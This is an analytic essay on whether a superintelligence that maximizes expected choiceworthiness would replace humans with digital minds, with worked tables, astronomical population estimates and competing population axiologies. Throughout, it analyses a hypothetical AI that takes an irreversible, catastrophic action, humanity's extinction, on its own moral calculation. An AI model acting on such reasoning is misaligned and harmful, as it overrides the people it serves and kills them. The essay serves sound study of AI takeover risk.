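# Astronomical stakes and human survival when moral uncertainty is handled by maximizing expected choiceworthiness

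## What the question is and how the decision rule works

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims are true, as distinct from uncertainty about the facts. For example, a person may know what twenty pounds would do for children at risk of malaria and still not know whether she owes it to them. The most prominent of the rules philosophers have proposed for acting under moral uncertainty is maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). For each option, the agent multiplies the probability that each moral theory is true by the strength of the reasons that theory gives for the option, then adds up the products. She picks the option with the highest sum. The rule looks harmless when the choice is between a restaurant meal and a bed net, but its results are harder to accept when the agent is very powerful and one of the theories puts an astronomical amount at stake.

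Suppose a superintelligence, a machine intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every domain, wants to do what is right but does not know which moral theory is true. It controls the land, energy and matter that humans need to stay alive, and it could use them instead for computers running digital minds. These minds are software, but assume they have well-being as people do. They would be happier than humans and far more numerous. If morality is about producing as much well-being as possible, leaving the resources with humans would waste an enormous amount of potential well-being. But taking the resources would be a grave wrong if morality forbids killing some to benefit others. The question is what an agent that gives some credence to both views would do if it maximized expected choiceworthiness (MEC), and whether humans would survive.

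The case comes from a passage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes and disputes in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). Bostrom imagines an AI instructed to do whatever is morally right, and supposes that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to yield as much pleasure as possible. Simulating human brains is an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so the likely result is that "we all die". Bostrom's AI is certain of the correct moral theory. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) contrasts a utilitarian AI, which could conclude that humans take up too much space and energy, with a Kantian one, which would have a duty not to kill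 them. If a single AI gives each of these moralities a reasonable probability, whether its uncertainty makes it safer depends on the rule for combining them.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, names three theses that must all hold for intelligence alone to make a superintelligence act on moral beliefs: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three, and Häggström doubts that they all hold. He concludes that building a superintelligence would doom humanity if they do and hedonistic utilitarianism is also true.

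Designers could also build the machine that way on purpose, and then it wouldn't matter whether moral knowledge motivates by itself. One design in Bostrom's book is already close to MEC. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) describes it as an AI with no fixed goal. The AI considers every possible utility function (a scoring of possible worlds), estimates how likely each is to be the right one, and acts on the average weighted by those estimates. Bostrom concedes that the computation is infeasible in practice, and no one yet knows how to specify what makes a utility function "right". *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog 2026), a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, similarly argues that humanity should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that look for the true moral theory and change their values as they learn. If there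 are no moral facts, those AIs would act like a parliament, with seats in proportion to the views that humans would reach on reflection. The parliament could choose differently from MEC because its members bargain, while MEC adds up weighted values, but under either approach moral opinion would govern the use of most resources.

Computer scientists have worked on smaller versions of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes and tests several algorithms for learning agents that are unsure between ethical theories, and *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) considers maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) as a candidate rule for such systems. However, the philosophical arguments for and against MEC are mostly about moral uncertainty in general, and their usual examples involve a dinner guest, a doctor or a donor. Applying these arguments to a superintelligence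 extends them beyond the cases they were written for, and some apply there better than others.

Moral uncertainty would not necessarily protect us from a superintelligence that follows MEC. Such an agent could be humble enough to spread its belief over many moral theories, yet still take a drastic and irreversible step because that step had the highest expected choiceworthiness. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) is more hopeful in *Humble Superintelligence*, which argues that designers could make a superintelligence aware that it may be wrong (humble), slow to disrupt (cautious), and unwilling to act without the support of others (multilateral). Schwitzgebel treats caution as often following from humility, but allows that designers could also instil it directly. Schwitzgebel also objects that decision-theoretic ethics makes every agent a decider for the whole world, so that if one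 person's action is enough to bring about an outcome, a single dissenter can impose it against the judgment of the other 99 percent.

### The rule and a worked example

The vocabulary comes largely from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*. An agent faces a set of options, of which she must take exactly one. Her *credence* in a moral theory is her degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1. The *choiceworthiness* of an option, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons that theory gives for choosing it. For MEC to apply, a theory has to do more than rank the options. It must also fix how the gaps between them compare, for instance that the gap between the best and the second-best option is twice the gap between the second and the third. The gaps must also be comparable from one theory to another, which is a serious demand when the theories are as unlike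 as Kant's and Bentham's. Where both conditions hold, the expected choiceworthiness of an option $A$ is

$$EC(A) = \sum_{T} p(T)\, C_T(A)$$

where $p(T)$ is the credence in theory $T$ and $C_T(A)$ is the choiceworthiness of $A$ according to $T$. MEC recommends whichever option has the highest $EC$. MacAskill and colleagues call that option "appropriate", to keep it apart from the option that is right according to the true theory, which the agent does not know.

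Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, works through a small case. An agent can avoid a trivial social awkwardness only by lying. She has credence 1/3 in Kantian deontology, on which lying violates a basic duty, and 2/3 in classical utilitarianism, on which the lie does a tiny amount of good. Baker assigns these numbers purely for illustration:

| | Kantian deontology (credence 1/3) | Classical utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
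|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

Telling the truth scores (1/3)(10) + (2/3)(1) = 4. Lying scores (1/3)(−100) + (2/3)(2) = −32. So she should tell the truth, even though she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that she ought to lie.

The result depends on the difference between the two options within each column, called the *stakes* according to that theory. The Kantian stakes are 110 points and the utilitarian stakes are 1 point, so truth-telling wins as long as the agent's credence in Kantian deontology is above 1/111, a little under one percent. It would still win if her credence were halved or cut to a tenth. In Baker's table, the minority theory with the large numbers happens to be the one that forbids using people. In the superintelligence's choice, the large numbers may be in the utilitarian column, and the same arithmetic then works against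 the people whom Kantian ethics would protect.

### Why anyone would decide this way

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness appeals partly because ignoring the size of the stakes seems reckless. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) consider someone with 51 percent credence in a theory on which an act is slightly better than its alternative, and 49 percent in a theory on which the same act is gravely wrong. Hardly anyone would go ahead just because the first theory is two percentage points more likely. In a more detailed example, a doctor named Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. She is sure that welfare can be added across individuals, but is evenly split on whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's or not at all. The whole vial would leave the human with welfare of 50 or the chimpanzee with 100,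 while splitting it would leave each with 49.

| | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (50%) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the human | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting is slightly wrong on both views, so Susan is certain that it is wrong, yet she should clearly do it. A rule that always follows one theory or another can never recommend splitting. The example is relevant to the fate of humans because the superintelligence may also have a compromise available that no theory ranks first.

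The main argument for MEC is an analogy with uncertainty about facts, where the standard advice is to weight each possible outcome by its probability. MacAskill and Ord see no reason to change the method when the uncertainty is about morality. Even necessary truths can be uncertain to a person. The thousandth digit of pi could not have been different, but someone who has not worked it out should still be willing to pay up to one dollar for a bet that pays ten dollars if the digit is a 7. This example answers the objection that moral truths, if there are any, are necessary, so it makes no sense to speak of a chance that one of them is false.

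A second case challenges the view that factual and moral uncertainty call for different decision rules. Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience (a factual matter) or about which capacities make something a person (a moral one). If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it could be vital for her to find out which kind she has before deciding, and MacAskill and Ord find that bizarre.

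I think most readers would agree that the analogy shows moral uncertainty deserves the same treatment as factual uncertainty, whatever that treatment is.

The analogy with factual uncertainty does not by itself show that moral uncertainty should be handled with a plain weighted average. MacAskill and Ord accept that if some risk-sensitive rule turns out to be correct for factual uncertainty, they would apply it to moral uncertainty too. Baker illustrates the assumption of risk neutrality with a choice between 49 dollars for certain and a fair coin toss for 100 dollars. An agent who maximizes expected dollars must take the toss, while a cautious agent can reasonably take the sure money. MEC in its original form treats choiceworthiness the way the first agent treats dollars. It therefore has the same problems as that attitude, including fanaticism, the willingness to trade any certain modest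 good for a tiny probability of a large enough one.

MEC's rivals include "My Favorite Theory", on which the agent follows the theory she finds most probable, and "My Favorite Option", on which she picks the act most likely to be permissible. Other philosophers reject hedging altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists Weatherson, Harman and Hedden among those who hold that what an agent ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on her beliefs about them.

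### The theories and the options

An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and by how much. The *total view* is the axiology on which an outcome's value is the sum of the well-being in it. Total utilitarianism adds that we ought to make this sum as large as possible. On the total view, human well-being counts no more than any other kind, and each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before. Digital minds therefore matter a great deal on this view. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that human biology limits how long we can live, how much joy we can feel and how many children we can have, and that these limits may loosen for machines.

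*Human-protective theories*, by contrast, are moral theories that rank sparing humans above replacing them, for reasons that can vary widely. A Kantian may hold that killing people to make room for happier beings treats them as mere means. Someone with a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, may see no loss in never creating the digital minds but a great loss in the deaths of existing people. A human-protective theory also need not be especially kind to humans. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* notes that a Kantian AI with a duty not to kill humans would not necessarily care whether they flourish.

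The superintelligence has three options in the simplest version of the case. Under *Replace*, it uses everything, including what humans need, and humans die out. Under *Reserve*, it uses everything except a share it keeps for humans. Under *Halt*, it leaves all resources unused. *Reserve* is modeled on Bostrom's response to the hedonium scenario, which was to set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and use the remaining hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a similar division, in which present human values govern the nearby region of space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible.

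Total utilitarianism puts Replace first, Reserve second and Halt a distant third, provided that the digital minds really are the more efficient producers of well-being. Every human-protective theory puts Replace below Reserve, though such theories may disagree about whether Reserve or Halt is best. Now let the agent have credence $p$ in total utilitarianism, $U$, and the rest of its credence in a single human-protective theory, $H$. Replace beats Reserve exactly when

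$$p\,[C_U(\text{Replace}) - C_U(\text{Reserve})] > (1-p)\,[C_H(\text{Reserve}) - C_H(\text{Replace})]$$

The left-hand bracket holds the utilitarian stakes, which depend on how much well-being the humans' share of the resources could support if others used it. These stakes are multiplied by the credence $p$, so the larger they are, the smaller $p$ can be before the verdict changes. They also depend on the available options. If Halt replaced Reserve, the bracket would hold the value of nearly everything in reach instead of the value of one share. Comparing the two sides requires an exchange rate between the two theories. Multiplying a tiny $p$ by a vast number and using the product without adjustment is a decision about how to treat small probabilities. The number is vast only if the value function keeps rising as minds are added; if it levels off, the last share of resources may be worth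 very little, even to a utilitarian. The same questions apply to the right-hand bracket, since the stakes might be just as large under a human-protective theory.

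## How much value a total view sees in the resources humans occupy

The utilitarian stakes in choosing between Replace and Reserve depend on how much well-being digital minds could get out of the land, energy and matter that humans use. On the total view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce roughly twice the value, because the extra resources can go toward creating more happy people. Most of us don't think of wealth this way, because one person soon runs out of ways to turn money into happiness. As Bostrom remarks in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of far more modest means.

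The linearity comes from separability, which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss in an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series (MacAskill 2025). On the total view, the value of what happens in one region of space and time does not depend on what happens in any other, so the value of the whole is the sum over the regions. A happy life near one star adds just as much whether the neighboring stars are empty or full of happy lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that practical matters such as specialization and trade can make the relationship nonlinear at small scales, but they expect these effects to even out at large ones. One exotic exception they mention is an agent hoping to create infinite value, which would try the most promising method first, so each further batch of resources would help it less.

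If every parcel of resources counts separately, then some arrangement of a parcel must yield the most well-being per unit, and the best possible future would contain as many copies of it as possible. This is the reasoning behind "hedonium", matter that produces as much pleasure as possible. Shulman (2012) introduced the word in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, along with "dolorium", matter that produces as much pain as possible. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Hedonium* gives a broader term, "utilitronium", which also covers theories on which something other than pleasure is the ultimate good. Nobody knows what the best arrangement would look like. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it could be the size of a planet and last for an epoch, or be a brief moment of bliss on a computer no bigger than a sugar cube.

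The best arrangement may also be far better than good ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey in which people compared the most intense experience of their lives with the second most intense, and more than half rated the first at least twice as intense. This is thin evidence about minds that don't exist yet, but if the pattern holds, a world of contented humans could contain far less value than the same resources might produce. Simon Knutsson, replying to Shulman, points out that comparisons of energy efficiency leave out the cost and difficulty of building the optimized hardware, and that hardware for pain might turn out cheaper to build than hardware for pleasure. The cost of construction matters less the longer the machines run. The worry about pain is harder to set aside, since a total utilitarian has to subtract any suffering the machines produce by mistake.

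### The scale of the universe

*Astronomical Waste* estimates how many potential lives are lost while the resources of space go unused. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about $10^{13}$ stars. Bostrom assumes that advanced technology could draw enough power from one star to run $10^{42}$ operations per second, and that a human brain performs about $10^{17}$. One star could then support $10^{25}$ simulated people, and the supercluster $10^{38}$. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means $10^{38}$ fewer lives, or about $10^{29}$ fewer for every second of delay.

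For readers who doubt that people could live on computers, Bostrom gives a second estimate that assumes ten billion biological humans around an average star. The loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second. The two estimates differ only in whether the people are biological or live on computers, which changes the figure per star by a factor of $10^{15}$.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a larger region, the 20 billion galaxies that a civilization starting from Earth could ever affect, which hold about $10^{22}$ stars. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. However, Pablo (2022), in a wiki entry on the size of the future, reports a later estimate by Bostrom that humanity could reach $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ stars, enough for $10^{35}$ biological humans or $10^{58}$ digital minds in total.

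The Sun could support an amount of well-being that is enormous by any human standard, even though it is a negligible fraction of any of these totals. That amount matters because maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) compares amounts of value rather than percentages. Proposals to leave humans a share can seem to give up very little because a total utilitarian who thought in percentages would hardly notice the loss of one star.

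### What digital minds would do better

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* explains why humans would be inefficient producers of well-being compared with software. Shulman and Bostrom start from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. They rename it a *super-beneficiary*, a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and argue that software could become one in several ways.

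The most certain advantage of digital minds is that they need few resources to maintain. A digital mind does not need food, housing or transport, and it does not suffer from pollution or old age. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. A month of human life would then use as much energy as 120 months of digital life. Given the hardware, a population of digital minds could also grow exponentially by copying, and an adult mind could replace a deleted one at once, while humans need nine months to produce a baby. Copying doesn't reduce what each mind consumes, but it would let digital minds quickly fill whatever space they had.

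Running digital minds faster leaves the total well-being per unit of hardware about the same, because doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware. An individual mind still gains a great deal, since computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, and a digital mind might therefore live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

Intensity is the most speculative advantage and could be the largest. Evolution shaped our pleasures and pains to promote reproduction rather than happiness. Boredom and tolerance weaken our pleasures. Our pains may also be stronger than our pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating improves them nearly as much per second. Engineers would not be bound by this history and might build minds whose pleasures were as strong as the worst human torments, or stronger.

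These points hold even if well-being consists of something other than pleasure. If it consists of getting what one wants, designers could create minds with desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. If it includes friendship, knowledge or achievement, digital minds could have more of those as well. On any of these accounts, human-sized minds would be the most efficient only by coincidence. If well-being rises more slowly than the resources a mind uses, the best use of resources is a huge number of tiny minds, and if it rises faster, the best use is a few giant ones.

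A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the claim that one digital mind could benefit more than one human with the claim that a great many digital minds could do so collectively. The distinction makes no difference on the total view, which only adds up welfare, but it matters to anyone who thinks we should compare claims one person at a time. On that approach, the claims of a trillion minds, each with an interest in living as strong as a human's, do not combine to outweigh one human's claim.

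Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that if everyone complied with simple utilitarianism once such minds exist, humans would hand over all their resources and "let humanity perish" as soon as humans stopped being useful. Shulman and Bostrom themselves prefer a compromise that leaves humans a share.

### One star's worth of minds

How much is at stake near home? The estimate that follows is illustrative arithmetic and comes from no published source. The Sun gives off about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, and a human brain runs on about 20. Suppose that digital minds need the same power as a brain, that machines capture all of the Sun's output, and that each mind is as well off as a typical human. Then the Sun could support

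$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{26}\ \text{watts}}{20\ \text{watts per mind}} = 1.9 \times 10^{25}\ \text{minds}$$

at any one time. Dividing by the 8 billion humans now alive gives about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ digital minds for each of them. Bostrom's inputs for an average star imply $10^{25}$ minds, which is within a factor of two.

Bostrom supposes that sudden extinction would cut an average of 40 years from each living person's life. For 8 billion people, that is 320 billion years of life. A population of $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ digital minds would together live through that much experience in about half a microsecond.

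The figure depends heavily on what we count as the resources humans occupy. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If humans kept that sunlight and nothing else, they would displace about $9 \times 10^{15}$ digital minds, or roughly a million for each living human. Minds that used less power than a brain, or were happier than we are, would raise either figure.

### The argument for replacing humans

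Some philosophers have argued directly that humans should make this exchange. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness. It also assumes that we could build them without our worst flaws, such as aging, cruelty and insatiable desires. The paper combines these assumptions with the *Future Beneficence Principle*, under which we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make the lives of future generations much better, even if different people will exist as a result.

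Shiller defends the principle by starting from the reverse case. Most people think it wrong to enrich ourselves a little while harming future generations far more, for instance by continuing to warm the climate. They think this even though a different policy would lead to different people being born, so nobody in the warmer world could complain that our policy made them worse off. The wrong, then, lies in choosing a population with less well-being over one with more. Shiller sees no good reason to condemn that choice while denying that we should choose the happier population when it is artificial.

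His conclusion, the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*, is that once we can design artificial creatures that have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. He thinks it about as plausible that we should end all animal life on Earth for the same reason, since life in the wild involves so much suffering.

However, Shiller's proposal is much gentler than Replace. He rules out force and suicide. Humans would have fewer children, or none, and the last generation would live out its days comfortably among its artificial successors. He doesn't claim that we would be obliged to do this, only that it would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do. A strict total utilitarian could not accept this delay. On the figures above, leaving the Sun to humans for one more century would forgo $1.9 \times 10^{25}$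 century-long lives to spare 8 billion people an early death. The ban on force has to come from some other part of morality, and an agent with only partial credence in that part would weigh the ban against the lives forgone.

*When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right*, an earlier essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues from the quality of a single life instead. A superintelligence's life might be more valuable than ours in the way that ours is more valuable than a cricket's, so failing to create a superintelligence would be a loss comparable to an existential catastrophe.

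Some people think that limits and failures give our lives depth. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections did them good, and that humans would be remarkably lucky to have the ideal amount of misery already. He responds to the suggestion that we improve humans instead of replacing them by arguing that evolution did not make our bodies easy to fix, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. He grants that humans add to the world's variety, but thinks a token number of us would be enough for that.

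Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, have a more basic objection to the bargain. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should therefore prevent their extinction. If that is right, no number of better lives elsewhere can make up for our extinction. But it is hard to see why only humans would have these qualities, and Lavazza and Vilaça do consider a successor that could carry on humanity's value if some other threat made extinction likely. *‘Humanity’*, a paper forthcoming in *The Monist*, argues that whether we should prevent human extinction often depends on what we mean by humanity, which depends on what we value about humans. Someone who values reason and culture may see digital minds as heirs, but someone who values the people and communities that exist now will see them as strangers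 who have displaced us.

A total utilitarian would reject both kinds of special value, since on the total view only the sum of well-being counts. So these objections count against replacement mainly as reasons for the superintelligence to put some credence in other moral theories. To lower the utilitarian stakes themselves, a critic has to challenge the assumptions behind the number of minds.

### Would the machines feel anything?

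If digital minds are not conscious, then on most accounts of well-being the $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ minds are worth nothing. Shiller and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* both assume that artificial consciousness is possible. Shiller argues briefly that if artificial parts can do everything that neurons do, we could build creatures that act just as we do, and there would be considerable pressure to think that they experience things as we do. He calls it "a very reasonable stance" to hold that we could never know whether we had succeeded in creating consciousness. He also warns that this objection does not address the moral question, so anyone who relies on it may have to concede as the science improves.

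The forum post *Digital Minds* raises a different doubt: the architectures that produce consciousness may have little commercial value, so companies would not build them. That could matter a great deal for the next few decades, but it matters less for a superintelligence trying to produce well-being, because it would choose an architecture for the experiences it supports. The superintelligence would need to know whether any computer can be conscious, and how to tell.

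An expected-value calculation multiplies the number of digital minds by the probability that the machines are conscious, so ordinary skepticism reduces the stakes but doesn't eliminate them. If that probability is only one in a million, the Sun still supports an expected 2.4 billion conscious digital minds for each living human.

But doubt about consciousness does give a total utilitarian a strong reason to wait. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that total utilitarians should put avoiding permanent failure ahead of settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a small fraction of what they could produce, while a permanent failure would lose nearly all of it. He estimates that cutting the risk of such a failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Covering the solar system with machines that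 feel nothing would be such a failure if nobody ever noticed the mistake. A century of research would use up only about one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than that. A total utilitarian superintelligence that was unsure about consciousness should therefore put off Replace until it had done the research. Humans would be safe until then, though the research might take a superintelligence less than a century.

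### Do copies add up?

The total view adds up well-being by definition, but that leaves open what to count. The cheapest way to fill the Sun's surroundings with happy minds might be to run the same program $10^{25}$ times. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. If it is the same person, and if that person's happiness doesn't grow with the number of instances, nearly all of the value disappears. A superintelligence could probably avoid the problem by making each mind a little different, at some cost in efficiency. (Whether variety is valuable in its own right is a separate matter.)

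Other views in population ethics give different totals. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only to the extent that its well-being exceeds some positive threshold, and subtracts value if it falls below. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a future full of happy but very short-lived beings could then be worse than nothing. Such beings might include digital minds that are run for one task and then shut down. The total view counts each of them as a gain, so people who care about future generations but reject that view need not accept the baseline figure.

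### How long would it last?

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates like Bostrom's leave out the chance that civilization ends early. Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument and challenges the size of the future. One estimate that he examines has the solar system supporting $10^{19}$ human lives per century for $10^8$ centuries, which makes $10^{27}$ lives. But a civilization has to survive each century to reach the next. If the risk of extinction in every century is $r$, the expected number of further centuries is

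$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} (1-r)^i = \frac{1-r}{r}$$

At a risk of 20 percent per century, close to several researchers' estimates for this century, that comes to only four centuries. The table shows Thorstad's results for the solar system alongside the baseline figure for the Sun with the same correction applied, assuming each life lasts a century.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected further centuries | Human lives in the solar system (Thorstad) | Digital lives on the Sun's full output |
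|---|---|---|---|
| None, for $10^8$ centuries | $10^8$ | $10^{27}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{33}$ |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | $10^{22}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{28}$ |
| 1% | about 100 | $10^{21}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{27}$ |
| 20% | 4 | $4 \times 10^{19}$ | $7.6 \times 10^{25}$ |

At the highest risk, the expected future is 25 million times smaller than if nothing went wrong. This seriously weakens any argument that multiplies the value of the present by billions of years. It does much less to protect the humans in the superintelligence's way, because even in the bottom row there are about $10^{16}$ digital lives for every human now alive. If both populations face the same dangers, the ratio between digital and human lives does not change. The table also suggests a fairer measure of that ratio, in which humans keep the whole Sun and spread out around it. Digital minds would then outnumber them by about two million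 to one, rather than $10^{15}$ to one.

The high risk may not last either. Thorstad discusses the *Time of Perils Hypothesis*, which says that the danger is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, and cites reasons to doubt it. A superintelligence that already controlled everything might well be past the worst dangers. Even a one-in-ten chance that the risk had permanently fallen would restore a tenth of the original total. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, similarly complains that academic critics of longtermism don't adequately consider uncertainty about which model is correct. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, tries to allow for less expansive futures and still expects about $10^{30}$ lives, most of them digital, or about $10^{28}$ on very pessimistic assumptions.

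Thorstad's last correction counts against humans because it lowers estimates of their future population. These estimates often assume that people will fill whatever space they have, but in rich societies people tend to have fewer than two children each. Thorstad cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more humans will ever be born if fertility settles at a low level, even with no risk of extinction. Designers could program digital minds to value expansion, and Thorstad thinks such minds might come much closer to the largest population their resources allow. He observes that anyone who values large digital populations may therefore want to secure their development "even at the expense of the safety and well-being of future human populations", and leaves readers to judge that implication.

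## How a theory held at low credence takes over the calculation

The condition for choosing Replace over Reserve can be written more simply. Let $p$ and $q$ be the agent's credences in total utilitarianism and in a human-protective theory, $G$ the gain from Replace according to the first, and $L$ the loss according to the second. Replace wins when $pG > qL$, or equivalently when

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{L}{G}$$

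The two credences affect the ranking only through their ratio. If a third theory rates the two options equally, it adds the same amount to both and doesn't affect their ranking, even if the agent thinks it far more likely than either of the other theories. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord 2017) gives the example of someone with credence 0.999 in a theory on which all options are equally good. She ranks her options as if she had considered only the other theories, which share the remaining 0.001.

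To put numbers into the formula, suppose that humans keep the whole Sun under Reserve. On the rough estimate above, $G$ is then about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ lives' worth of well-being for each living human. Let $k$ be the weight of killing one human, measured in the same unit, so that $L = k$. (Philosophers disagree about how to fix such an exchange rate, or whether one exists.) Replace wins when

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{k}{2.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 4 \times 10^{-16} \times k$$

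| Weight of one killing ($k$) | Replace wins when $p/q$ exceeds | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 life | $4 \times 10^{-16}$ | 1 in 2.4 quadrillion |
| 1,000 lives | $4 \times 10^{-13}$ | 1 in 2.4 trillion |
| 1 million lives | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | 1 in 2.4 billion |
| 24 trillion lives | $10^{-2}$ | 1 in 100 |

With $k = 1$, killing someone is exactly as bad as losing one life's worth of well-being, and most people think it is worse. MacAskill and colleagues use a ratio of 1,000 between killing and letting die to illustrate ordinary morality. Even at $k$ = one million, a very strict view of killing, an agent who thought total utilitarianism a billion times less likely than the protective theory would choose Replace. In the last row, total utilitarianism is one percent as likely as the protective theory, and humans survive only if killing one person is worse than losing about 24 trillion happy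 lives.

These thresholds fall if the machines run for many generations, because $G$ then grows while the number of killings stays at 8 billion. They rise in proportion if humans need less than the whole Sun.

The size of $G$ comes from the number of digital minds, so they don't have to be ecstatic for the calculation to work. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* cites a remark by the philosopher Derek Parfit about Nozick's utility monster. Parfit observed that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life, but not hard to imagine a very large population.

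The total view differs from what Greaves and Ord call a "hysterical" theory, such as a variant of an ordinary moral theory on which everything matters a million times more. That variant would carry a million times the weight in the calculation, but nobody has much reason to believe it, so an agent can limit its influence by giving it a very low credence. The total view values each life at the ordinary rate, and its stakes are enormous because it counts so many lives.

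### The competing axiologies

The inequality above involves only two theories and one estimate of the Sun's capacity. Greaves and Ord prove a more general result about an agent who is unsure how to value populations. They call the decision rule "expected moral value", which is MEC applied to axiologies, and they say one theory "overpowers" another when it does what this report calls *swamping*.

Uncertainty about population axiology is reasonable because every known axiology has an implication that most people find hard to accept. Greaves surveys them in *Population axiology*. The total view implies Parfit's *Repugnant Conclusion*, that any population of very happy people is worse than some sufficiently large population whose lives are all barely worth living. The average view avoids this but implies the *Sadistic Conclusion*, that adding people who suffer can be better than adding people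 whose lives are good. Suppose 100 people each have a well-being of 100. Adding one person at −100 lowers the average to about 98, while adding 100 people at 50 lowers it to 75, so the average view favors adding the one miserable life. Impossibility theorems show that no axiology can satisfy all of the conditions that seem compelling at first, so accepting any axiology means giving up at least one of them.

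The table lists the value functions that Greaves and Ord compare. Here $n$ is the number of people who ever live, and $\bar{w}$ is their average lifetime well-being.

| Axiology | Value of a population | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $\bar{w}\,n$ | The sum of everyone's well-being |
| Average | $\bar{w}$ | Numbers make no difference in themselves |
| Variable value I | $\bar{w}\,g(n)$ | $g$ rises with $n$ but levels off toward a ceiling |
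| Variable value II | $f(\bar{w})\,g(n)$ | Average well-being also has diminishing returns |
| Presentist | $\bar{w}_P\,n_P$ | Counts only people who exist at the time of the choice |
| Necessitarian | $\bar{w}_N\,n_N$ | Counts only people who will exist whatever the agent chooses |
| Critical level | $(\bar{w} - \alpha)\,n$ | Each life counts by how far it exceeds a fixed level $\alpha$ |

The variable value views behave like the total view when there are few people and like the average view when there are many. The presentist and necessitarian views are person-affecting views, meant to capture the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". None of the formulas gives extra weight to the worse off, but Greaves and Ord show that replacing the ordinary average with another kind of mean would add this weight without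 changing their results.

### Why the total view wins in large populations

The first scenario adds one person to an existing population. Her life is worth living, but she is less happy than average, say at 50 when the average is 100. On the total view, adding her is worth 50 whatever the size of the population. On the average view, adding her to a population of 10 lowers the average by about 4.5 points, but adding her to a population of a million lowers it by only 0.00005. On the variable value views, the value of adding her also approaches zero as the population grows, and on the two person-affecting views it is zero at any size. (Critical-level views behave differently and need separate treatment.) So if the existing population is large enough, an agent with any credence at all in the total view should add her.

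Philosophers designed variable value views to respect the intuition that adding a below-average life improves a nearly empty world but makes a crowded one worse. An agent who splits her credence between the total and average views and applies MEC moves in the opposite direction, ending up closer to the total view in the crowded world.

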